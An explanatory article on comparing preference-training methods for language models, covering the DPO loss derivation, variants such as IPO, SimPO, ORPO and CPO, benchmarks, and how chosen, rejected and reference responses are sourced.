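# Choosing Chosen, Rejected and Reference Responses When Comparing Preference-Training Methods

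## What is being compared when alignment methods are compared

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, label the better answer in each pair, and adjust the model to favour answers like it. In the established method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model first learns from the labelled pairs to score answers, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that training the language model on the pairs with a single loss function can replace both steps. This method, DPO, is simpler to run and needs less computation. Other researchers have since proposed dozens of variants, usually with a table in which the new method outperforms the others.

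Each row of such a table gives the score of a finished model. That score depends on the loss function, but also on the starting model, the source of the answers in the training pairs, the frozen model that anchored the training, and the answers against which a judge compared the finished model's output. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) points out that papers on new methods use different base models, datasets and evaluations, which makes comparison across papers unreliable. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) calls the choice of algorithm "far less important than the initial model and the data used". If that is right, a ranking of methods may mostly reflect differences unrelated to the methods.

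### Three kinds of checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters. A pretrained base is a checkpoint trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, so it continues a prompt when a user would expect a reply. Lambert gives Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and remarks about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through fine-tuning and preference training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms, and stops.

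A supervised checkpoint, or SFT model (for supervised fine-tuning), comes between these two. Developers make it by continuing the base model's next-token training on example conversations, so that it learns to imitate the responses in them. Preference training usually starts from this checkpoint. In the smaller Tülu 3 models, for example, Llama-3.1-8B is the base, Tulu-3-8B-SFT is the supervised checkpoint, and Tulu-3-8B-DPO is the result of preference training. All three are public, so anyone can measure what each stage added.

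An instruct checkpoint is the chat model that a developer releases, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Outside researchers often start from one because it already performs well, but they may not know how it was trained. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) started half of their main experiments from instruct checkpoints. They note that it is unclear whether these had received only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or the complete RLHF pipeline, and call them SFT models for simplicity. Other papers use similarly loose labels. *The Geometry of Learning* (2026) lists Llama and Qwen Instruct models in a column headed "SFT", beside the Tülu checkpoint that fits the label, and Li's "base model" is Qwen 2.5 Instruct. Preference training that starts from an instruct checkpoint may therefore be a second round, following an undisclosed first one.

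### From a preference pair to the DPO loss

Take the prompt "How long should I boil an egg?" and two answers:

- "Seven minutes in boiling water sets the white and leaves the yolk soft; ten sets both."
- "It depends on how you like your eggs."

When a labeller prefers one of two answers to a prompt, the prompt and its answers form a preference pair. The preferred answer is usually called the chosen response, written $y_w$ for "winning", and the other is called the rejected response, $y_l$ (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). In the original RLHF pipeline, the supervised checkpoint generates both answers and people label them. Many current datasets contain answers from other models, so responses may be on-policy (sampled from the model in training or its starting checkpoint) or off-policy (from any other source).

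To learn from such pairs, a method needs a rule that connects the quality of answers with the choices people make. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each answer $y$ to prompt $x$ a numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability of a preference depend on the gap between two rewards:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

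The labeller picks the first answer 50% of the time when the reward gap is zero, 73% when it is 1, and 95% when it is 3. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities. In RLHF, developers fit the reward model by maximizing the probability of the dataset's labels under this formula.

They then train the language model, written $\pi_\theta$, on a second objective:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

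The first term is the average reward of the answers the model writes. The second is a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the supervised checkpoint. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for an answer, averaged over the model's own answers. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those it learned from, and because the language model could otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

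DPO follows from the fact that this objective has an exact solution. The best possible model takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. But one can turn the equation round and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

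The awkward last term depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry model ignores constants common to both. It cancels. Put the model in training in place of the ideal model $\pi^*$, and what remains of each answer's reward is its implicit reward:

$$\hat r(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The DPO loss for one pair depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards:

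$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)$$

The implicit reward replaces the reward model's score and measures how much more probable an answer is under the trained model than under the reference model.

Computing the loss takes four numbers: the log-probability of each answer under each model. Suppose they are as follows for the egg pair.

| | Model in training | Reference model | Shift |
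|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −40 | −44 | +4 |
| Rejected response | −31 | −30 | −1 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are 0.4 and −0.1. The gap is 0.5, $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.622, and the loss is $-\log 0.622 = 0.474$. At the first step of training, when the model and its reference are identical, both shifts are zero and the loss is $\log 2 = 0.693$, so the loss on this pair has fallen. But the model still gives the rejected answer a much higher total log-probability, −31 against −40, partly because the rejected answer is shorter and has fewer tokens to predict. The DPO loss measures change relative to the reference model, so it can fall without the chosen response becoming the more probable one. This can happen even after correcting for length. Meng and colleagues found that, after DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about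 half of the training pairs.

### The variants, and one pair under four losses

Five other methods recur in the comparisons. The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, where $h$ is the chosen response's shift minus the rejected response's shift. In the egg example, $h = 5$.

- IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), from Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, sets a fixed target for the difference in shifts: $(h - \frac{1}{2\tau})^2$.
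- KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, needs no pairs: it takes single answers labelled desirable or undesirable and moves each one's implicit reward above or below a threshold estimated from the KL divergence.
- CPO (Contrastive Preference Optimization), which *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced for machine translation, drops the reference model and adds a term for imitating the chosen response: $-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(s_w - s_l)\big) - \lambda\, s_w$, where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the log-probabilities that the model in training gives the chosen and rejected responses.
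- SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) also drops the reference model, divides each log-probability by the answer's length in tokens, and demands a margin $\gamma$: $-\log\sigma\big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\big)$.
- ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization), from Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, is a one-stage method: it adds to the ordinary imitation loss on the chosen response a penalty that shrinks as the odds of the chosen response rise above those of the rejected one.

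These formulas can disagree about the same model on the same pair. Suppose the chosen answer has 20 tokens and the rejected one has 10. Under IPO with $\tau = 0.1$, the target for $h$ is 5, which this pair already meets, so the loss is zero and training leaves the pair alone. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) describes IPO as a regression toward a constant margin over the reference model. DPO still pushes the two answers apart. SimPO uses the average log-probability per token, which is −2.0 for the chosen answer and −3.1 for the rejected one. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, its loss is 0.168, and the pair is largely settled. CPO uses total log-probabilities, where the rejected answer leads by 9, so at $\beta = 0.1$ its preference term has a loss of 1.241 and pushes nearly twice as hard as DPO. The raw loss values are not on a common scale, but the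 methods do differ in which pairs they train on hardest.

### Benchmarks

Most of the papers score finished models on open-ended questions, with a strong language model as judge. Meng and colleagues set out the standard versions of three benchmarks:

- AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo judges whether the model's answer is better than GPT-4 Turbo's own; papers report a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which reduces the advantage of long answers.
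- Arena-Hard has 500 technical problem-solving questions, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and answers from an older GPT-4 as the opposition.
- MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, and GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo grades each answer from 1 to 10 with no opponent.

Benchmark names stay the same while the details of the evaluation change. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on an open model family, gives AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores for its DPO experiments, but uses Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-27B as the judges. It warns that the scores are comparable only within a table, and it lists each run's gain over the SFT model that the run started from.

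### Three things called "reference"

This literature uses the word "reference" in three senses. One is the reference model, the frozen network that supplied −44 and −30 in the egg calculation above. It assigns probabilities to existing answers and doesn't need to write any itself. How to choose this model is a separate question.

A reference answer is a text that developers can use in different ways. Suppose a cookery writer answers the egg question with a short table of times for soft, medium and hard yolks. Developers can use that answer as a target for supervised fine-tuning, as the chosen response in a preference pair, or as a guide for a judge to what a correct answer contains.

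The baseline response is also a text, but it is used in the evaluation. If the egg question were on AlpacaEval 2, the baseline response would be GPT-4 Turbo's stored answer, and the judge would compare it with the trained model's answer. Replacing it with a weaker answer would raise the win rate of every model in the table without changing any of them.

Authors switch between these senses of "reference" without saying so. Hong and colleagues put "without Reference Model" in their title, then explain the imitation part of their loss in terms of "reference answers". Meng and colleagues call SimPO's reward "reference-free" because it needs no reference model, but elsewhere say that a newer GPT-4 writes more accurate "reference answers" for judging. CPO, as *InPars+* (2025) describes it, replaces the reference model with a uniform distribution, but its training data include human "reference translations".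 A single text can also fill two roles. Ethayarajh and colleagues measured win rates against responses, many of them written by humans, that would have been the fine-tuning targets for the test prompts. The reference answer is then also the baseline response, and a 50% win rate means parity with those writers, whereas on AlpacaEval 2 it means parity with GPT-4 Turbo.

### Loss comparisons and recipe comparisons

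"Comparing methods" can mean two different experiments. A loss comparison changes only the loss function, to find out what it contributes. A recipe comparison runs each method's whole pipeline as its designers intend, to find out which produces the better model.

Li compared the DPO loss with 19 variants, using one codebase to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model five times with each loss on the same pairs. The trained models were tested on grade-school mathematics problems. No variant beat DPO by a statistically significant margin, and SimPO did significantly worse, by 11.5 percentage points.

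Even with everything else fixed, researchers must still choose the settings inside each loss. Li reports a single $\beta$ of 0.1, with $\gamma = 0.5$ for SimPO. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO, because a per-token average is much smaller than a total. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the egg pair's lead of 1.1 per token counts for only 0.11 against a required margin of 0.5, so a pair that was nearly settled now falls well short. SimPO's poor results at this scale may therefore reflect its settings as well as its formula. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, instead tuned each loss separately, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. They too found that most reported advantages disappeared, with the tuned methods performing about as well as DPO or worse. The agreement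 between two such different designs makes the result more credible for the variants as a group than for SimPO in particular.

Hong and colleagues compared two training recipes. They trained the pretrained base Mistral-7B with ORPO on UltraFeedback, a public set of prompts and model-written answers rated by an AI judge. The other recipe was Zephyr's, which started from the same base but used supervised fine-tuning on a second dataset, followed by DPO on UltraFeedback. The ORPO model scored 11.33% on AlpacaEval 2, and the better Zephyr model scored 10.99%. Each score has an uncertainty of almost one point, so the evidence supports a tie, which is still a good result for a pipeline with one fewer stage. The comparison does not isolate the effect of ORPO's loss, because the starting checkpoint, the amount of data and the number of stages also differed.

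A recipe comparison also depends on running the rival recipe well. When Hong and colleagues trained Llama-2 with supervised fine-tuning and DPO themselves, the outputs were too poor to evaluate, which they treat as evidence for ORPO. Bad DPO settings could equally explain the result, since Lambert recalls that the first successful DPO models all depended on finding an unusually low learning rate.

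Holding the training setup fixed can be unfair to a recipe. To compare losses on equal terms, Gorbatovski and colleagues gave ORPO a separate supervised stage and a $\beta$ parameter, neither of which it originally had. They report that these changes improve its results, so the loss comparison is fair to ORPO's formula. But a developer who chose ORPO to avoid the extra stage would learn little from the comparison about the method as published.

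### Two labs, one table

Suppose two labs publish results for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Lab A starts from Mistral's released instruct checkpoint, has it write five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, lets a ranking model pick the best and the worst as a pair, and trains with DPO. Lab B starts from the pretrained base, makes its own supervised checkpoint from a public dialogue dataset, and trains with SimPO on UltraFeedback's existing answers. Meng and colleagues ran both of these pipelines, and also the two with the losses exchanged. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

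| | Lab A's checkpoint and pairs | Lab B's checkpoint and pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 17.1% | 8.4% |
| DPO | 26.8% | 15.1% |
| SimPO | 32.1% | 21.5% |

With the checkpoint and the pairs held fixed, SimPO beats DPO by 5.3 points in Lab A's setup and by 6.4 in Lab B's. (These figures come from SimPO's designers, who report tuning the rival methods as well.) The labs' published results alone, 26.8% for Lab A's DPO and 21.5% for Lab B's SimPO, would suggest instead that DPO is the better loss by 5.3 points. Lab A's lead came from its setup, because its starting checkpoint was already 8.7 points ahead before either lab had trained on any pairs, a wider gap than the one between the published results.

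Subtracting the starting scores does not fix the comparison. DPO gains 9.7 points in Lab A's setup and 6.7 in Lab B's, so the gain from the same loss depends on the checkpoint and preference pairs used.

The published numbers are a fair test for a company that wants a good 7-billion-parameter chat model and is free to use either pipeline. Lab A's full pipeline produced the better model, but it includes the undisclosed training behind Mistral's instruct checkpoint. A developer that has pretrained its own base model has no such checkpoint, so it can follow only Lab B's recipe.

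## Where chosen and rejected responses come from

Lab A and Lab B both used UltraFeedback's prompts, but Lab A took its answers from the checkpoint it was about to train, while Lab B took its answers from a collection of other developers' models. Researchers make preference pairs in at least six ways, and each relies on an assumption about the checkpoint that training starts from.

| How the pairs are made | Who writes the responses | Who picks the chosen one | Starting checkpoint |
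|---|---|---|---|
| Two samples | The supervised checkpoint | Human labellers | That same supervised checkpoint |
| Model pool | Four models out of 17 | GPT-4 | Any checkpoint that already answers prompts |
| Regeneration | The starting checkpoint, five times | A ranking model | A supervised or instruct checkpoint |
| Self-play | A supervised dataset and the current model | Nobody: the dataset's response always wins | A checkpoint trained on that dataset |
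| Translation triplets | A human translator, GPT-4 and the model to be trained | Automatic quality scorers | A model that already translates |
| Stronger over weaker | A larger and a smaller model | Nobody: the larger model's response always wins | A supervised checkpoint, which may be better than both writers |

### Two samples and a human label

Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO using the same kind of preference pairs as the original RLHF pipeline, where the supervised checkpoint generates both responses and people label the one they prefer. Since training starts from that checkpoint, the model might have generated either response itself.

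DPO can train on preference pairs from any source, including pairs the reference model didn't generate. Rafailov and colleagues expected people to reuse public datasets because collecting new labels is expensive. They recommend using the checkpoint that generated the pairs as the reference model. If that checkpoint isn't available, they fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use that as the reference, to bring it closer to the unknown model that generated the pairs.

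### A pool of models and one judge

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human labellers with GPT-4 and the checkpoint with a pool of 17 models, from GPT-4 down to Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. For each of 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, four models drawn at random from the pool wrote answers, each under a randomly drawn principle, such as an instruction to be truthful. GPT-4 then read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Because GPT-4 was also in the pool, it sometimes scored its own answers.

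The pool includes several sizes of the same model family because models in a family tend to write alike, so a given style appears in both good and bad answers. A model trained on the data then has less opportunity to learn that a style is good in itself.

DPO needs pairs of responses, but UltraFeedback has four scored answers per prompt. Most later papers use the "binarised" version from *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), which takes the answer with the highest mean score as the chosen response and draws the rejected one at random from the other three. Tunstall and colleagues used a random draw to add variety and make the task harder. If the four means are 4.8, 4.5, 3.0 and 1.5, for example, the gap within the pair is equally likely to be 0.3, 1.8 or 3.3 points, whereas always rejecting the worst answer would give 3.3.

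Tunstall and colleagues also established the pipeline that Lab B followed. Its supervised stage uses UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues generated by GPT-3.5-Turbo. A model trained on the full set made capitalization errors and would preface an answer about cleaning a car with a disclaimer that it had no personal experiences. They therefore filtered the set to about 200,000 dialogues. They trained the pretrained Mistral-7B base model on these for one epoch (one pass through the data), then ran three epochs of DPO on the binarised UltraFeedback pairs.

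Meng and colleagues follow this pipeline in the half of their experiments that starts from pretrained bases. *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) uses the same pairs on the UltraChat checkpoint and directly on the pretrained base. Papers can therefore use identical pairs but start from very different models.

No person compares answers in this pipeline, so *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes training on UltraFeedback as distillation from more capable models. The pool of models that wrote the responses excludes Mistral-7B but includes GPT-3.5-Turbo. The supervised checkpoint has already learned to imitate GPT-3.5-Turbo's dialogues, so some responses will be closer to the checkpoint's own style than others.

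### The model's own answers, ranked

For their instruct checkpoints, Meng and colleagues kept UltraFeedback's prompts but discarded its answers to reduce the mismatch between the training pairs and what the model itself would write. As in Lab A's pipeline, the starting checkpoint writes five answers to each prompt, and a ranking model, PairRM, picks the best and the worst. The sampling temperature, which controls how much the answers vary, is 0.8.

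Choosing the best and worst of five responses widens the contrast between chosen and rejected. If the scores for a prompt are normally distributed, the two differ by 2.3 standard deviations on average, about twice the gap between two random samples. The contrast still can't exceed the range of answers the model gives. The contrast also depends on the ranker. Meng and colleagues report significantly better results when a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, ranked the responses.

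Regenerating responses also makes it harder to compare starting checkpoints. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct each generate their own chosen and rejected responses, so two experiments that use UltraFeedback prompts may have no responses in common.

### Reference answers that always win, and ones that can lose

Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN) makes preference pairs from an ordinary supervised dataset. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), a paper on a training toolkit that includes SPIN, describes the procedure. The model answers every prompt in the dataset. The dataset's answer is the chosen response, the model's answer is the rejected one, and training uses the DPO loss. At the end of each iteration, the trained model becomes the new reference model and generates the next set of rejected responses.

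SPIN treats the dataset's answer as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected without checking which is better, so it trains against the model's answer even when that answer is clearer. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), which introduced the method, proves that training converges only when the model's distribution of answers matches the dataset's. At that point the chosen and rejected responses are statistically indistinguishable, so there is nothing left to learn. The model's answers can therefore get only as good as the dataset's, which in UltraChat were written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. SPIN also starts from a checkpoint already trained to imitate those answers because, as Saeidi and colleagues note, it reuses the data from the supervised stage.

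In the translation data used for CPO, the human reference can be the rejected response. Each source sentence has three translations: the human reference, one by GPT-4, and one by the model to be trained. Automatic metrics score each translation without comparing it to a reference. The highest-scoring translation becomes the chosen response, the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one, and the middle one is discarded. Suppose the human translation scores 0.82, GPT-4's 0.90 and the model's 0.86. GPT-4's translation is chosen, the human reference is rejected, and the pair contains nothing the model wrote. For another sentence, the model's translation might score highest or lowest, so whether a pair includes the model's own writing varies within the dataset.

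### A stronger model over a weaker one

The Tülu 3 recipe is a larger version of the UltraFeedback approach. Strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, answer 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scores the answers at a cost of about $10,000. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) replaced the strong models and the GPT-4o scoring with two small models. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one, so the pairs needed no labelling. They then trained the same supervised checkpoint, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, on the same prompts and averaged the results over 11 benchmarks.

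| Preference pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (supervised checkpoint) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's GPT-4o-scored pairs | 63.0 |

The 3B model scores only 57.5, so the student scored well above both its teachers. Geng and colleagues explain this with the delta learning hypothesis, which holds that a pair can improve a model even when the chosen response is no better than the model's own responses, as long as it is better than the rejected one. Training the model to imitate the same chosen response would not help and might make the model worse.

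A toy experiment shows how supervised training differs from DPO, which follows the direction of the difference between two responses and can go far beyond both. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct writes an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Supervised training on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on each side left it nearly unchanged at 6.1.

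Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. The student has parameters $\theta$ and gives an input $x$ the label 1 with probability $\sigma(\theta\cdot x)$. Two teachers, with parameters $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, supply a chosen label $y_c$ and a rejected label $y_r$, each 0 or 1. The loss is $-[\log p_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_r\mid x)]$. Since $\log p_\theta(1\mid x) - \log p_\theta(0\mid x) = \theta\cdot x$, the loss equals $-(y_c-y_r)\,\theta\cdot x$, and each training step adds a multiple of $(y_c-y_r)\,x$ to the student's parameters. Inputs on which the teachers agree have no effect. Averaged over normally distributed inputs, the step points along

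$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

Let $\theta^*$ be the correct parameters, scaled to length 1. The component of $v$ along $\theta^*$ is $\cos(\theta_c,\theta^*) - \cos(\theta_r,\theta^*)$, which is positive whenever the chosen teacher is more accurate than the rejected one, even if both are bad. The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' mistakes. It can outweigh the useful component if it reinforces the student's own mistakes, but randomly directed errors rarely point in similar directions in a space with many dimensions.

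*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, applies the idea to models that reason at length before answering. Reasoning is public for only a few such models, so the developers could not assemble a varied pool. They took chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. Further supervised training on the chosen responses lowered a 7-billion-parameter supervised checkpoint's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it from 70.3 to 72.9.

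Model size is an imperfect label. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, it agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of pairs, and relabelling the data with GPT-4o brought no improvement (62.9). It may be less reliable on harder material. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked size-based labels against known correct answers, using the minority of pairs where exact matching could separate the responses. The labels were right for 84.5% to 89.1% of these pairs on agentic tasks, but only about 66% on reasoning tasks.

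Some pairings also make the student worse. When Geng and colleagues trained the Tülu checkpoint to prefer responses from Qwen 2.5 72B over those from the 32B or 14B model, its performance dropped. They suspect that both responses were so much better than the student's own that lowering the probability of either one did harm. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* reports a 1.3-point loss on a question-answering test after Qwen3-8B was trained to prefer a 7B search model's responses over those of the 3B version.

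Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took a dataset of judged responses from many models, made for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, and had fixed pairs of models rewrite the responses while keeping the prompts. Training on the original data raised the OLMo 2 model's supervised checkpoint by an average of 4.8 points over four benchmarks. Training on the rewritten data lowered it by 0.14 points, averaged over several model pairs. Six released chat models also did worse when trained on data from a single pair.

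Their explanation is that two fixed writers give themselves away. Take any surface feature, such as bullet points, and let $p_c$ and $p_r$ be the shares of the chosen and rejected writers' answers that have it. Someone who looks only at that feature can pick out the chosen response with accuracy

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If a larger model writes the chosen responses and uses bullet points in 80% of them, while a smaller model writes the rejected responses and uses them in 30%, bullet points alone identify the chosen response 75% of the time, guessing at random when both or neither response has them. More data from the same two models won't reduce that accuracy, and the student can lower its loss by learning to use bullet points. With many writers, a model that uses bullet points heavily is sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so bullet points become a weaker cue. UltraFeedback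 uses a mixed pool of models for this reason.

The measurements fit this account. Qwen3 4B's answer was longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 82% of response pairs, whereas the chosen response was longer in 55% of pairs in the original dataset. Pairs of OLMo 2 models had no such length gap, but for one pair of models, a simple classifier could still tell chosen from rejected answers to mathematics problems by formatting alone, with an AUROC of 0.83 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). When Curci and colleagues drew responses from nine models, still without a judge, the average result improved for three of the four models they trained, but it remained well below the result with judged data. They did not remove the style cues and retrain, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

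Geng and colleagues also tested the larger OLMo-2-7B-SFT and found that their Qwen 2.5 pair matched OLMo 2's judged data (55.0 against 54.8). Curci and colleagues did not test that pair, and their results do not refute this finding. A single pair of models can evidently replace a judge in some setups, but model size alone is not enough to tell which pairs will work.

### Two definitions of "on-policy"

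A response is usually called "on-policy" if the model being trained wrote it. Strictly, this covers only what the model writes with its current parameters, as in reinforcement learning, where new samples arrive throughout training. DPO normally uses a fixed dataset, so researchers also count samples from the starting checkpoint. Meng and colleagues call their regenerated pairs only "closer to" on-policy. They generate the samples in a single pass before training, and the model moves away from them as it learns.

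*P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, uses a different definition. It counts a response as on-policy, regardless of who wrote it, if the reference model gives it a non-trivial probability, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x) > \epsilon$ for some small $\epsilon$.

Their reason is that, under the KL penalty, the ideal model only reweights the reference model's probabilities, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero however good it is. They add that DPO's gradient vanishes for a very improbable chosen response, because dividing by a tiny reference probability makes the response's implicit reward very large. This second argument fails at the start of training, when both implicit rewards are zero and every pair therefore has the same gradient weight of one half, however improbable its responses.

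A fixed threshold $\epsilon$ on total probability would classify long answers as off-policy merely for being long. A 300-token answer with an average log-probability of −0.5 per token has a total probability of about $10^{-65}$, even if the model has just written it. An average per token avoids this problem, and Zhang and colleagues filter their data by perplexity, which is such an average.

The two definitions agree on easy cases and diverge on others:

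| Response | Written by the model or its starting checkpoint? | Probable under the reference model? |
|---|---|---|
| Stored sample from the starting checkpoint | Yes, but not by the current parameters | Yes, if that checkpoint is the reference |
| Sample from an earlier training stage | No | Usually |
| Sample from a smaller model in the same family | No | Often, but it has to be measured |
| The model's answer with a few words corrected | No | Depends on the new words |
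| The model's answer rewritten by a stronger model | No | Less likely the more has changed |
| The model's answer to a different prompt | Yes, but not for this prompt | Depends on how much the prompt changed the answer |

When training runs in rounds, responses may come from an earlier checkpoint. Suppose a team samples pairs from its supervised checkpoint, trains with DPO, and reuses the pairs for a second round. The pairs are on-policy in the first round, but by the second they come from a superseded model, although they may still be quite probable under the current one. SPIN avoids this problem for its rejected responses by generating new ones at each iteration, but its chosen responses stay off-policy throughout.

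*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trains Nemotron-8B on mathematics with pairs written by a sibling model, Nemotron-4B. The pairs are off-policy because Nemotron-8B didn't write them, even though a single model wrote both sides. The experiment tested all four combinations of correct and incorrect answers as the chosen and rejected responses. The 8B model improved from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% with every combination, including those in which the chosen answer was incorrect. Correctness therefore accounts for little of what the model learned from these pairs.

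A pair can also be half on-policy, with only one of its responses coming from the model being trained. In one experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. This raised its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3, whereas supervised training on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7.

The difference between judging a response by authorship and by probability is clearest when the response has been rewritten. Suppose the model answers the egg question with "Seven minutes in boiling water" and an editor changes "seven" to "six". The model didn't write the new sentence, so it is off-policy by authorship, but the model may assign it almost as high a probability as the old one. Zhang and colleagues class answers corrected by people or by another AI as off-policy because they rely on outside sources, though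 their own definition would require measuring the probability of each answer.

Their method produces a better answer by giving the model an enhanced image and a special prompt and, for some pairs, also changing how it picks each word. They then train the model to give that answer to the original image and prompt. They call the answer on-policy by definition because the model's own parameters produced it. But a model can write something with this help that it would rarely write without it, so the answer is not a sample from the distribution that training adjusts.

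In a published comparison, it is easier to check who or what wrote the responses than how probable they are under the reference model, because a description of the data is enough. Probability is closer to what the loss depends on, but checking it requires the reference model and the responses themselves.

### Why a pretrained base makes poor on-policy pairs

A pretrained base model can generate both responses in a pair, and the pair would be on-policy by the usual definition, but only some of its samples answer the prompt. If one in 20 samples were an acceptable answer, then with SimPO's five samples per prompt, 77% of prompts would yield no acceptable answer. For those prompts, the ranker would still choose a best and a worst, and training would favour one unusable text over another. About 20% of prompts would yield exactly one acceptable answer, and those pairs would mostly teach the model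 to answer instead of rambling. Only about 2% would yield two or more, and even then the rejected response would nearly always be unusable.

Supervised training is a more direct way to teach a model the habit of answering, so Meng and colleagues regenerate pairs only for instruct checkpoints. Supervised training is still necessary when the pairs come from other models. When Tunstall and colleagues ran DPO on UltraFeedback from the Mistral base model, without supervised training first, the model failed to learn from the feedback.

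### What open datasets and models use

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, used the same DPO setup to compare five public preference datasets: TuluDPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, Code-Preference-Pairs, and a mixture called ORPO (not the training method of the same name). They started from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B checkpoints fine-tuned on Tülu's supervised data. TuluDPO gave both models their best average over 14 benchmarks, raising Llama from 50.1 to 54.0 and Qwen from 56.6 to 59.6. UltraFeedback raised them to 51.4 and 58.4. Starting from Tülu's supervised data may have favoured Tülu's pairs, but the gaps show how much the dataset can matter when the loss stays the same.

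They also had a separate reward model score every pair. In every dataset except the code one, it scored the chosen response higher only 70% to 80% of the time. Some of these disagreements will be the reward model's errors, and others involve answers of nearly equal quality. They used the scores, along with ratings of prompt quality and task type, to select pairs from all five datasets for a new mixture, UltraMix. It is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and outperforms it on key benchmarks.

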